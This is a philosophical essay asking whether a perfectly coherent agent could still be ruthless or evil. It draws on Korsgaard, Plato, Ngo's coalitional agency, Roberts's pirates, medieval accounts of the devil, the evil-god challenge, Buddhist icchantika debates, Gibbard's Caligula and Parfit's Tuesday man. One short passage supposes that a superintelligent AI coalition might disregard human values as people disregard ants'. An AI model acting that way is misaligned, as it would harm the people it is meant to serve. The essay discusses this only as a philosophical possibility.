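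Her example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes inside for it, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who suggests a beer. The bar is so noisy that he gets a headache, and he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Each impulse displaced the one before, and Jeremy carried none of them through.

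Korsgaard argues that to be more than a series of impulses, a person needs principles that reach beyond the present moment. If someone could will something on one occasion without committing to anything about other occasions, nothing would distinguish the person from the impulse. Even if she is right, a slave trader who has spent forty years buying people cheaply and selling them at a high price meets this requirement far better than Jeremy does. To exclude the trader, Korsgaard needs something besides unity, and she tries to provide it by arguing that reasons are public.

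Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, objects that Korsgaard's theory cannot account for evil actions and evil people. Korsgaard treats bad action as defective and thinks that action comes in degrees. But if the degree depends on how unified the agent is, a carefully planned massacre is more fully an action than Jeremy's evening out. Rose-Barry concludes that anyone who wants to explain agency by self-constitution should drop the parts that come from Plato and Kant. That may go too far, since Jeremy does differ from someone who carries out a plan. But they differ in competence, and the trader is very competent.

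### Drives that strike a bargain

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, has revived the idea of a mind with many members. His *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests, bargain with one another and try to lock in their influence. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he calls the principles of agency scale-free, meaning that lessons from economics and politics also apply to single minds. Plato made the same assumption when he extended his argument from a city to two people and then to one.

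No court enforces a bargain between parts of a mind. *Coalitional agency* suggests that an agent might keep its past commitments because, if it broke them, it could hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This resembles Plato's justice among the parts of the soul. Ngo describes the proposal as speculative, but a simple case shows how such a bargain could work.

Imagine a ruler with two drives, one for wealth and one for glory. If they cannot agree on a plan for the year, the ruler dithers and each drive gets 2 points. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargains of this kind. For each plan, take what each side would gain over deadlock and multiply the gains:

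N = (wealth − 2) × (glory − 2)

The two sides should choose the plan with the highest product. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it never passes over a plan that would be better for both sides, it treats sides in identical positions alike, it ignores the units in which each side counts its points, and it keeps its choice when someone removes an option it did not choose.

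| Plan | Wealth | Glory | Nash product | Townspeople killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid merchants all year | 10 | 2 | 8 × 0 = 0 | 300 |
| Hold public games all year | 2 | 10 | 0 × 8 = 0 | 0 |
| Trade, and spend the profits on games | 6 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0 |
| Take a city and spare its people | 7 | 6.9 | 5 × 4.9 = 24.5 | 0 |
| Take a city and kill its people | 7 | 7 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5,000 |

The drives settle on the massacre, and choosing between plans by lot would not improve the product. The agreement is stable as long as either drive can bring back the deadlock, since both would then fall from 7 points to 2. From the outside, the ruler looks like a single agent with the utility function

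u = wealth + glory

This gives the massacre a score of 14, sparing the city 13.9, and every other plan 12. Neither calculation includes the deaths, so the ruler kills 5,000 people to gain an extra 0.1 points of glory.

Now add a third drive, pity, which also gets 2 points from deadlock. Suppose it gets 0 from the massacre, 5 from taking the city but sparing its people, and 8 from trade. Pity will block the massacre, which gives it less than deadlock does. Multiplying the three drives' gains over deadlock gives 5 × 4.9 × 3 = 73.5 for taking the city but sparing its people and 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 for trade, so the ruler trades. The townspeople are safe because one of the drives already included concern for them when the bargaining began.

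Bargaining can even make a mind less coherent in the formal sense. *Coalitional agency* draws on Scott Garrabrant's arguments that a bargain between agents need not respect the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A mind with two drives that want the same indivisible prize might prefer a coin toss to giving either drive the prize outright, because the toss is fair. The independence axiom forbids this preference in an agent that is otherwise indifferent about which drive wins, a problem that doesn't arise for a mind with one obsession.

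Plato was therefore right that an agent cannot get far if its parts keep thwarting one another, and that the remedy resembles justice, with agreements that hold and a division that every part can accept. If a completely unjust person cheats even himself, he could not carry out a plan. But the argument does not show that any of the parts must care about other people, so it does not rule out a ruthless but orderly mind. Whether such a mind would have to deal fairly with other agents for selfish reasons is a separate question.

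Ngo finds it easy to honour the wishes of his younger selves now that he is smarter and has more resources. He hopes that AIs will treat humans the same way, though he warns against wishful thinking. But his younger selves had a say in what he became. A commenter on *Coalitional agency* expects well-organised coalitions to beat power-seekers and points to the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for tolerating local customs, at least among peoples who surrendered. The same commenter admits that a superintelligent coalition might respect human values no more than we respect those of ants.

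### The pirates' articles

Some robbers, such as pirate crews, wrote their rules down. In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson studies how these crews governed themselves. They had to stop their captains from preying on them and keep the peace on board, or they would have had less plunder to share. Crews elected their captains and could depose them. They also elected a quartermaster, who shared out food and loot so that the captain could not take more than his share.

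Leeson includes the articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew. Roberts was one of the most successful pirates of the early eighteenth century. Every man had a vote on important matters and an equal claim to fresh food and strong drink. Anyone who cheated the company of even a dollar's worth of plunder faced marooning. Nobody could strike another man on board, and quarrels had to wait until the ship reached land. A man who lost a limb received 800 dollars from the common fund. The captain and the quartermaster each took two shares of a prize, the master, boatswain and gunner one and a half, the other officers one and a quarter, and ordinary sailors one.

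Pirates show that careful fairness inside a group can go with complete disregard for people outside it. Charles Johnson's history of the pirates, published in 1724, describes what Roberts's crew did at Whydah, in West Africa, when the captain of a slave ship refused to pay a ransom. They decided to burn the ship and sent a boat to take off the Africans on board. Unchaining them was slow and the pirates were in a hurry, so they set fire to the ship with eighty people still in chains. Pirates were still human beings, and some were no doubt fond of their shipmates, so they are not examples of minds without moral motives.

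## The devil, the evil god and the being beyond salvation

Plato thought that a completely unjust man could never get anything done. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa who wrote around the year 400, went further and held that nothing completely evil could exist. As a young man he had followed the Manichaeans, who believed that a good power and an evil power are fighting over the world. He later saw evil as a privation, the lack of a good that a thing ought to have. Blindness is a privation in a person but not in a stone, because stones are not supposed to see. On this view everything that exists has some good in it, and a thing that lost all its good would cease to exist.

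This rules out a being of pure malice, but little else. Augustine counts existence, life and intelligence as goods, so a brilliant murderer who lives to ninety has plenty of goodness in this sense, and the devil has more. Christian theologians accepted that the devil exists and reasons well. They had to explain how a mind that God had made good could turn bad with nobody to tempt it, and why it never turned back.

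### Anselm's angels

Anselm, a monk who later became archbishop of Canterbury, wrote *On the Fall of the Devil* in the 1080s as a dialogue with a student. The student accepts that evil is a privation of good, but thinks one could just as well call good a privation of evil. He also wonders how evil, if it is nothing, can frighten people and make them work so hard at wicked deeds. As Williams explains in *Be anxious for nothing*, Anselm's reply depends on distinguishing two kinds of good. Advantage is whatever an agent thinks will make it happy, and justice is uprightness of will, kept for its own sake. Anselm imagines building an angel in stages to see what each kind of good contributes.

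1. The first angel has only a will for advantage. It pursues the greatest advantages it thinks it can get and, if it can get nothing better, settles for the pleasures of animals. Anselm considers it neither just nor unjust, because it has no power to want anything else.
2. An angel with only a will for justice is morally neutral too, for the same reason.
3. An angel with both wills can let justice govern its wish for happiness, or can abandon justice. Only this angel can be good or bad.

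The devil had both wills and chose advantage over justice.

The first angel is the nearest thing in medieval theology to a mind without human moral psychology. Its goals are coherent if it ranks its advantages consistently, and Anselm finds no fault in it. He thinks a creature owes justice only if it once received justice, so the devil is guilty because he had a moral motive and gave it up. A mind that never had such a motive might be very dangerous without being guilty.

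Anselm also denies that an evil will is any less real than a good one. He holds that injustice is only an absence, and that the desires justice no longer governs do the harm, just as wind and waves wreck a ship that has lost its rudder. Williams concludes that Anselm keeps little of the privation theory. The ship image suggests a will tossed about by its desires, like that of Plato's tyrant, but the argument does not require those desires to conflict.

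### Why the devil never changes his mind

People repeatedly sin, repent and receive forgiveness. Barnwell, in *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?*, calls it a mystery that the devil has no similar chance. Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known explanation in the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, in the 1260s.

Aquinas first explains how an angel could sin at all. In question 63, *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, he says that an adulterer chooses something bad because passion or habit makes it look good at that moment. An angel has no body and so no passions, and before its first sin it had no bad habits. It must therefore have chosen something good in the wrong way, as someone might pray while ignoring the order of service. The devil wanted perfect happiness, which is good, but he wanted to get it by his own power and not as a gift from God. This didn't require any ignorance,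 only a failure to consider something he should have considered. Envy came afterwards, because he wanted to be uniquely excellent and anyone else's excellence got in the way.

In question 64, *The Punishment Of The Demons*, Aquinas argues that the fallen angels' choice is permanent. They keep all their natural knowledge, and good angels even tell them things. They lose completely only the kind of knowledge that produces love for God. Human beings reason step by step, so they can always go back and reach a different conclusion, and their wills can change with it. An angel understands a matter all at once, as people grasp that a whole is greater than its part. It is free before it chooses, but afterward no further reasoning could change its mind.

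The devil no longer believes he can have what he wanted. Aquinas compares him to a man who wants to commit murder, loses the power to do it and still wishes he could. The devil regrets his punishment but not his sin. He sometimes tells the truth to deceive someone, and sometimes admits it unwillingly because the evidence compels him.

Aquinas's devil is therefore reflectively stable and yet mistaken, even by a standard of his own, since he still naturally desires the happiness from which he has shut himself out. This desire does not make his preferences contradictory, because someone who longs for an impossible thing can still rank the possible ones. His stability is more open to question. Full reflective stability requires full information and the power to change, and the devil lacks both that power and the knowledge that would make him love God. A mistake theorist could say that this knowledge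 would cure him. But it would do so by giving him a new love, which is more than most people mean by informing someone, and Aquinas thinks that no amount of ordinary information would help. Zhukeepa comes close to Aquinas's view when he concedes that Voldemort might stay mistaken forever.

Aquinas denies that any demon could be evil by nature. A fox can be sly by nature without fault, but he thinks every mind is naturally inclined towards good in general. He also argues that the devil could not have sinned in the first instant of his existence, because what a thing does in that instant comes from its maker, and God cannot cause sin. This second argument applies only to minds with a perfect maker. Aquinas says that a leg defective from birth limps from the start, so by his own account a faulty maker might produce a mind that goes wrong from its first moment.

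John Duns Scotus, who wrote a generation later, rejected most of this. According to *The Angelic Will*, he held that a will can sin even when the intellect has made no error and overlooked nothing. He thought the demons committed many sins and could have repented after each one, until God decreed that they had gone too far. Braekman (2023), in *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology*, adds that the later theologian Francisco Suárez read Scotus as saying that the demons' wills remained whole after the fall. In his last treatment of the demons' obstinacy, Aquinas included God's refusal of the grace of conversion among its causes.

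Scotus's devil is a better example than Aquinas's of someone who does evil without any confusion. But he stays evil because of God's decree, and without it he might have repented. Neither theologian describes a devil who makes no mistake and would also stay evil without God's intervention.

### "Evil be thou my good"

If evil is only an absence, it seems that nobody could want it for itself, because there would be nothing to want. Many theologians and philosophers have therefore held that whoever wants or does something sees it as good in some respect, a thesis called the guise of the good.

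Augustine's own boyhood theft is an awkward case. He and his friends stole pears and fed them to pigs. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear* quotes his confession that he had "no temptation to ill, but the ill itself", and treats the theft as wrong done only for the sake of doing wrong. But Augustine kept looking for an explanation. He was sure that he would not have done it alone, and he suspected that he had enjoyed doing as he pleased, in feeble imitation of God's power. A boy might find both company and a sense of power good.

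The usual test case is Satan's speech in the fourth book of John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667). Satan first blames destiny for making him so great, since a lesser angel would have been content. New Ohio Review's *Milton's Satan and the Grammar of Evil* (2017) points out that he then examines himself. He asks whether he had the same free will and power to stand as the others, and admits that he had. He considers repenting, but predicts that if God restored him, he would soon take back whatever he had sworn in pain. He says "Evil be thou my good" only after this. Pace's Voldemort may have considered becoming only slightly kinder, but Satan considers full repentance and decides that it would not last.

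In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe discussed this line of Milton's and argued that we can keep asking Satan what is good about evil until he gives an answer we can understand. He might say that good is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free. Milton's next lines support her, because Satan adds that through evil he will at least share the rule of the universe with God. Oderberg (2015) remarks in *All for the Good* that nobody could have foreseen how intense the debate about Anscombe's thesis would become.

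Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that wanting something is separable from thinking it good. Someone who is depressed may see as clearly as ever what would be worth doing and have no desire to do it. This example is compatible with the guise of the good, which says that people cannot want something without seeing good in it. Stocker's cases of perversity, in which the badness of an act attracts people, are a greater threat to that view.

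David Velleman complained in 1992 that Anscombe had turned Satan into a lover of the good, who chooses evil only because he thinks it is better. Velleman argued that a desire need not aim at the good in the way a belief aims at the truth, so a perverse Satan could want evil while agreeing that it was not worth wanting. *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?* (Fremstedal, 2019) uses the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard to support Anscombe. Kierkegaard imagined a slip of the pen that comes alive and refuses to let the author correct it. Even this defiance has a purpose, which is to serve as evidence that the author is a bad writer.

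Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend a modest version of the thesis, on which people do what seems to them good or the least bad thing available. That seems right about most wrongdoing. But a ruthless mind is possible whether Anscombe or Velleman is right. If Anscombe is right, Satan only has to find something in evil that he values, even if it is good for nobody else. An agent that wants everyone to suffer meets this condition because it sees something to be said for suffering. If Velleman is right, Satan doesn't even have to do that. The thesis would exclude such agents only if "good" meant "morally good", and then it would be false of ordinary thieves.

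In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Immanuel Kant called a will diabolical if its motive is defiance of the moral law, and he denied that human beings could have one. In his view, bad people put self-love before the law but cannot reject it entirely, because every human being is aware of it and feels some pull from it. Someone who always puts self-love first can still do terrible things without being motivated by defiance of morality. Kant's devils who could form a state are selfish rather than diabolical in this sense. His denial applies only to humans, and extending it to other rational beings would require a form of motivational internalism.

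### Could a god be evil?

Perhaps devils can be evil only because their knowledge and power are limited. In *The evil-god challenge*, the philosopher Stephen Law (2010) considers a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and completely evil. Most people find this idea absurd because they think the world contains too much good for such a god to have made it. Law asks why the evil in the world doesn't count just as heavily against a good god. Believers in a good god have explanations for evil, but a believer in an evil god could give parallel explanations for good.

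| Why a good god allows evil | Why an evil god allows good |
|---|---|
| Without free choice, people could not be virtuous | Without free choice, people could not be guilty |
| Suffering builds character | Happiness makes the later loss of it hurt more |
| God has reasons that humans cannot understand | God has reasons that humans cannot understand |

In *The evil-god challenge*, Collins extends the parody to the privation theory. The theory holds that evil is only a lack of good, but a worshipper of the evil god can say that good is only a lack of evil, as Anselm's student had suggested. *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) argues instead that the good in the world does not refute an evil god, so Law has not shown that belief in one is unreasonable. This defends belief in a good god, but it also means taking an evil one more seriously.

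Richard Swinburne, a Christian philosopher, thinks the two gods are not on a par because the evil one is impossible. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, quotes his claim that it is "logically necessary" for an omniscient and perfectly free being to be perfectly good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An omniscient being knows every truth, including truths about which actions are morally best.
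2. To recognise that an action is best is to recognise an overriding reason to do it.
3. A perfectly free being is under no influence that could keep it from doing what it sees most reason to do.
4. So an omniscient and perfectly free being always does what is best.

The Secular Frontier's *The Perfect Goodness of God* (2013) explains that Swinburne uses this argument to show that the idea of a perfectly good person is coherent, since it follows from another coherent idea. If he is right, the argument also shows that the idea of an omniscient, perfectly free and evil being is contradictory, which is the strongest of the five charges that "anti-natural" can express.

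The first premise assumes moral realism, since an omniscient being can know moral truths only if there are some. The second assumes that moral reasons outweigh all others, so a being that saw the moral truth but cared more about something else would be mistaken about reasons. Swinburne's argument also requires that recognising a reason moves a being to act on it. The third premise provides this by excluding anything that could move the being to act otherwise.

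Suppose the agent that wants everyone to suffer became omniscient. If its wish for suffering counts as an influence that interferes with its freedom, the agent is not perfectly free and Swinburne's argument does not apply to it, so it could know everything and still want everyone to suffer. If the wish does not count as interference, it may give the agent a reason, and Swinburne would have to show that the moral reasons against hurting people outweigh it for this agent too. Either way, knowledge alone would not make the agent good. A mother's fondness for her children is presumably the same kind of influence as the agent's wish, so Swinburne's God does not need human moral psychology to be good.

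Aquinas could not extend this argument to angels, because in his account the devil had no passions and was not ignorant when he sinned. Aquinas instead explains God's goodness by comparing God to a craftsman whose hand is itself the rule for engraving. Such a craftsman could not engrave wrongly, and God's will is likewise the rule for everything God does. But an evil god could claim the same about his own will, unless there is some standard of good apart from the will of whoever rules.

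Mawson discusses another difficulty, raised by Wes Morriston. If there is a possible world in which God maliciously tortures an innocent child, God is not necessarily good. If there is no such world, there is something God cannot do, and a being otherwise like God who could do it would seem more powerful. A defender of Swinburne can answer that never doing what it sees no reason to do does not make an agent weak.

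Law replies that if an evil god is impossible, we can still ask whether the good in the world would have been enough to refute one, and if so, why the evil in the world does not refute a good god. Even if Swinburne's argument succeeds, it covers only a being that knows everything and is perfectly free. Milton's Satan has neither property, and neither does anyone else people are likely to have to deal with.

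### Who can come back

The most hopeful view of the devil is named after Origen, a third-century theologian. According to Jerome, in a passage Braekman quotes, Origen taught that demons willing to turn to better things could become human beings and, after a long or short punishment in human bodies, rise again to the rank of angels. This became known as universal restoration, the doctrine that every rational creature will eventually return to God. Jerome was hostile to Origen, however, and Origen complained in a letter that his opponents had misrepresented his view of the devil. Augustine objected to the doctrine because the Bible speaks of an eternal fire for the devil and his angels. The emperor Justinian condemned it in 543. It also appears in a list of condemnations associated with the Council of Constantinople in 553, although historians disagree about whether the council formally adopted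 the list.

Aquinas's more interesting objection was that if every will can always turn, then the saints in heaven can fall. A believer in restoration therefore has to say that becoming good is permanent in a way that becoming evil is not. Zhukeepa needs the same asymmetry, and it is hard to see how either could establish it without already assuming that evil is a temporary mistake. Suárez thought that God always forgives those who truly repent, and that the demons therefore remain unforgiven because they cannot repent.

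Buddhists had a similar argument about the icchantika, a being said to be incapable of awakening. The Mahayana version of the *Mahaparinirvana Sutra*, a scripture that reached China in the early fifth century, teaches that all sentient beings have the Buddha-nature and will one day become Buddhas. But *The Problem of the Icchantika in the Mahayana Mahaparinirvana Sutra* (Liu, 1984) shows that the sutra's first five chapters make an exception for the icchantika, who commits the worst crimes, denies that actions have consequences and is too proud to feel any shame. These chapters compare teaching an icchantika to watering a scorched seed, which will not sprout after thousands of ages of rain.

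The Chinese monk Daosheng disagreed, arguing that even icchantikas could become Buddhas. Koseki's *Prajnaparamita and the Buddahood of the Non-Sentient World* describes how he defended this thesis when only a short translation was available. According to Wikiwand's *Nirvana School*, the Buddhist community banished him around 428 for contradicting scripture. A longer version arrived in 430, and its later chapters supported his thesis.

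Liu thinks that different people wrote the earlier and later parts. According to the last part, "incurable" describes only an icchantika's present condition, like that of a man who has sunk into a cesspool until only the tip of one hair shows. No being has a fixed nature, so lost goodness can come back. Liu finds this hard to square with the original definition of an icchantika as someone who never works for the good. He adds that a father may love all his children equally without all of them responding. According to these chapters, icchantikas will certainly awaken once they give up their evil mind, just as Origen's demons could return if they were willing. Neither condition establishes whether a being content with its evil mind would ever give it up.

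The dispute continued for centuries. *Huizhao's Doctrine of the Buddha-Nature and His Critique of Fabao's Teaching* (Liu, 2003) describes it in seventh-century China, and *The Buddha-Nature Controversy* (500 Yojanas) covers a later round in Japan between the monks Saichō and Tokuitsu.

### How to treat the wicked

If restoration is true, punishment is treatment that will one day end, and believers should expect to share heaven with people who are now cruel. Augustine rejected restoration but still wanted Christians to pray for their enemies, because the Church does not know which living people will be lost. If it did know, he writes in the *City of God*, it would no more pray for them than for the devil. Aquinas likewise held that any human sin can be pardoned before death. For both, charity towards the living does not depend on everyone being good deep down, but it would lose part of its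 basis if someone could reliably identify the hopeless cases.

The Buddhist texts are both harsher and more compassionate. Liu quotes a passage from the middle chapters in which killing an icchantika is no more sinful than mowing grass or cutting up a corpse. In the same chapters, bodhisattvas who see icchantikas heading for hell resolve to be born there too, so that they can teach any who repent even for a moment. In Wisdom Library's *Mahayana Mahaparinirvana Sutra*, the Buddha says one teaches an icchantika out of loving-kindness and to plant a seed for later, even if no good comes of it in this life.

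The last chapters promise that every icchantika will awaken, yet they still say that it is murder to kill an ant but not to kill an icchantika. Believing that everyone will eventually be saved therefore does not guarantee that one will treat them well before then.

*Some More Equal than Others* (Golding, 2022) describes other Buddhist lists of people and beings to be excluded. One, in a dialogue called *The Questions of King Milinda*, is of those who could not gain full insight even if they practised correctly. It includes animals and children under seven as well as people who had killed their parents, so incapacity did not always mean wickedness. *Who Were the Icchantikas?* (Karashima, 2007) argues that the original icchantikas were probably respected, conservative monks who refused to accept new teachings about the eternity of the Buddha. If so, the people whom it was considered no sin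 to kill were condemned mainly for preferring the older scriptures.

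## The perfectly consistent Caligula

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagined a man called Caligula, after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, whose one aim in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible. His beliefs, preferences and plans all fit together. He has none of the weaknesses of the earlier villains. Voldemort may never have compared himself with anyone much kinder, Plato's tyrant could not control his appetites, and Aquinas's devil longed for a happiness he had put out of his own reach. Caligula is like the suffering-lover whose preferences satisfied the axioms of decision theory, but he can also listen to an argument and answer it.

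Allan Gibbard invented him as a reply to Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that anyone who acts for reasons at all is committed to morality. In *The Sources of Normativity*, which began as lectures in Cambridge in 1992, Korsgaard wants to know what entitles moral claims to govern us, especially when they require something hard, such as giving up our lives. Her answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To decide, they need a reason.
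2. They find reasons in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as teacher or friend. A teacher who sold good marks would no longer be a teacher in her own eyes.
3. Nobody has to be a teacher, but a creature that reflects needs some identity or other, because otherwise it would have no reason to do anything.
4. So anyone who values a particular identity must also value being a reflective creature, which Korsgaard calls humanity.
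5. Reasons are public, so anyone who values humanity in themselves must value it in everyone.

Caligula could accept the first four steps and go back to work.

### Can a reason be private?

For the fifth step, Korsgaard adapts an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever they have a certain sensation, where nothing outside their mind helps determine whether "S" is correct. The diarist cannot distinguish using the sign correctly from only seeming to, so the sign has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks a reason only one person could have would have the same defect, because a reason is also something one can get wrong.

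She adds that we ordinarily can't help treating one another's words as reasons. If you hear someone call your name, you stop, or you know that you are ignoring them. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You may carry on, but you now realise that you would resent such treatment and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop, so you have to admit that you have one too.

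Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to understand a reason. Caligula understands his victims' reasons for running away, just as a chess player understands why an opponent wants to protect the queen, but understanding this doesn't give the player a reason to help. Caligula even takes his victims' pleas into account, but he counts them as reasons to continue.

He could also make his reasons fully public. Suppose he holds that anyone's suffering, including his own, gives everyone a reason to increase it. His utility would then be

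u = s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

where s₀ is his own suffering. Asked how he would like to be tortured, he could answer that he would hate it and that this would be an excellent reason to do it. R. M. Hare had discussed a similar character in 1963, a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish.

The Golden Rule, which appears in many religions, is to treat others as you would wish to be treated. It restrains someone who wants mercy and thinks that what holds for one person holds for everyone. A Caligula who wants only other people to suffer can reject the idea that the same standard applies to everyone, and one who welcomes suffering for all, himself included, can make others suffer without breaking the rule.

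### The Mafioso's code

G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, thought her account of obligation would also apply to immoral codes. He described an idealised Mafioso who sees no point in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping a promise just because he made it. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he would rather run away, he steels himself, because if he ran he would no longer be the man he takes himself to be. This fits Korsgaard's description of obligation, so the Mafioso seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing.

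Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, but thought he had stopped reflecting too soon. In her view, if he asked why strength and honour should matter to him, he would find that they matter only because his humanity does. He would then have to value everyone's humanity and give up being a Mafioso. This reply depends on the claim that reasons are public, as the argument against Caligula does, so it is no stronger than that argument.

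Cohen also doubted that people who do wrong always threaten their identity. According to the blogger Matthew Wang Downing, Cohen thought that a person might see one of his acts as wrong and yet typical of him. Downing points out that Cohen and Korsgaard mean different things by identity. Cohen meant a person's loyalties, which may be to particular friends or relatives as well as to general principles, while Korsgaard meant someone's identity as a free and rational agent. But Caligula seems to keep his identity in Korsgaard's sense too, since he reflects and chooses as well as anyone.

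The Mafioso probably has much of human moral psychology, since he feels shame and cares what his associates think. Caligula needs none of this, so he is the better test of whether coherence alone leads to morality.

Gibbard thinks it does not. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), he writes that two people could agree on every fact of empirical science and still disagree over whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Whoever is wrong need not have misunderstood a concept or made a mistake in logic. In Gibbard's account of moral thinking, to judge that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it, even for situations one will never be in. Someone who condemns Caligula plans not to torture anybody if they were ever in his position. Caligula plans the opposite, and each plan is consistent.

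This is awkward for constructivists, who share Korsgaard's general approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* defines constructivism as the view that if there are truths about what we ought to do, they are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. A moral realist can say that Caligula is wrong even though he is consistent, but a constructivist has to find an error in his reasoning or show why there need not be one.

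### A week with the Tuesday man

Derek Parfit gave another test of coherence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures much as other people do, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much, and that he will mind it when it comes. He would still choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday.

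Suppose he needs an operation that would cause him 100 units of pain on a Tuesday or 10 on a Wednesday, and he will pay up to a dollar to avoid each unit he cares about. Before Tuesday, he gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he counts the Tuesday operation as 0 units and the Wednesday one as 10. When Tuesday arrives, he gives its pain full weight and counts the Tuesday operation as 100. On Sunday he has an appointment for Wednesday, and a dishonest clerk starts selling him changes to the date.

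| Day | Tuesday operation counts as | Wednesday operation counts as | What the man does | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0 | 10 | Pays 5 dollars to move it to Tuesday | 5 dollars |
| Monday | 0 | 10 | Keeps the Tuesday appointment | 5 dollars |
| Tuesday | 100 | 10 | Pays 80 dollars to move it back to Wednesday | 85 dollars |
| Wednesday | 0, since the next Tuesday is a week off | 10 | Pays 5 dollars to postpone it to the next Tuesday | 90 dollars |

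By Tuesday afternoon he has the appointment he started with and 85 dollars less. The cycle starts again on Wednesday, and the clerk can collect 85 dollars a week until the man's money runs out. The man's preferences are coherent on any single day, so the clerk can exploit him only by dealing with him both before and on Tuesday.

If the man foresaw all this, he would refuse the first offer. But the clerk can use his foresight against him, as the dean did with Gustafsson's job candidate. Suppose the appointment is for Tuesday from the start. On Monday the clerk announces that on Tuesday he will offer to move it for 80 dollars. The man knows he will accept, which on Monday looks like a loss of 90, counting 80 dollars and 10 units of pain. So he pays the clerk 60 dollars not to make the offer. He keeps his Tuesday appointment, which he could have kept for free by refusing the clerk on both days.

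To protect himself from the clerk, he has to give k the same value every day. If k is always 1, he is like the rest of us and keeps the Wednesday appointment. If it is always 0, even during the operation, he moves the appointment to Tuesday once and has no wish to move it back. He prefers the Tuesday operation whenever k is below 0.1. Any constant value stops him from moving the appointment back and forth, so consistency over time requires a steady attitude to Tuesdays, but not necessarily the usual one.

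Parfit thought it irrational not to care about agony merely because of the day on which it falls. He concluded that the nature of pain gives us a reason to avoid it, whatever we want. If he was right, Caligula might similarly be overlooking a reason that his victims' pain gives him.

### Street's eccentrics

Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Like Korsgaard, she is a constructivist, but she thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. Critics object that Caligula would then have excellent reasons to torture people, and the Tuesday man would have excellent reasons to choose agony. Street accepts this conclusion about such characters, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. She argues that philosophers usually describe them in a line or two, and readers fill in the rest with ordinary human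 psychology. If we work out what these characters would have to be like, she argues, they turn out to be much stranger than the descriptions suggest, and it is no longer obvious that they are making a mistake.

A critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes how Street does this for the Tuesday man. If his attitude changes at midnight, his earlier and later selves work against each other. On Monday he plans to make himself suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plan. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, which makes Monday's plan look like an injury to someone else.

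Street therefore turns to a man she calls Indy, whose attitude stays the same. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. Since he does not really suffer on those days, he can sensibly prefer to have his operations then.

The post objects that Indy is no longer indifferent to Tuesdays as such, because his preference follows the change in how he feels, not the name of the day. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. To remove this difference, the post proposes a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session involves intense suffering, if necessary after someone has brainwashed him into thinking it is Wednesday.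 The Wednesday session involves only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

The objection shows that filling in the details does not always make an eccentric look reasonable. But it relies on our sense that choosing the Tuesday session would be irrational, and does not show that this choice contradicts anything else the man wants. Street and her critic still disagree over whether that sense is evidence about his reasons or only about ours.

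Caligula also becomes stranger as we describe him in more detail. Suppose that a thirty-year-old prisoner would suffer 5 units a year for another forty years, or 200 in all, and that a spectacular execution would cause him 50. A cruel emperor might enjoy the execution, but the consistent Caligula would spare the man because killing him would produce 150 fewer units of suffering. He would pay for medicine that kept people alive without making them comfortable, and he would want the population to grow. He would not care whether he saw the results. If he could hurt more people by drafting an obscure regulation than by ruling Rome, he would give up the throne to draft it. Revenge, friendship, fame and even his own survival would matter to him only as means of causing suffering.

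Hardly anything of the emperor remains in the sketch, and we may well have trusted our reaction to it too much. But the details that make Indy easier to understand also make his pain easier for him to bear, while nothing we learn about Caligula makes his victims suffer less. We are therefore likely to remain horrified by him as we learn more. Street can agree that this horror is appropriate and that we have every reason to stop him. She denies only that our horror shows he has misunderstood his own reasons.

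Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends Street's position against constructivists who find it too hard to accept, some of whom look for a minimum that every rational agent must value. Barros suspects that part of our dissatisfaction comes from habit. When we disagree with people about values, we usually look for an inconsistency and find one, so it is hard to believe that Caligula has none. Barros also cites experiments in which participants often said that two people could disagree morally without either being wrong, especially if the two came from very different cultures. However, a large minority said that at least one of them had to be wrong, and the studies did not test judgments about a perfectly coherent torturer.

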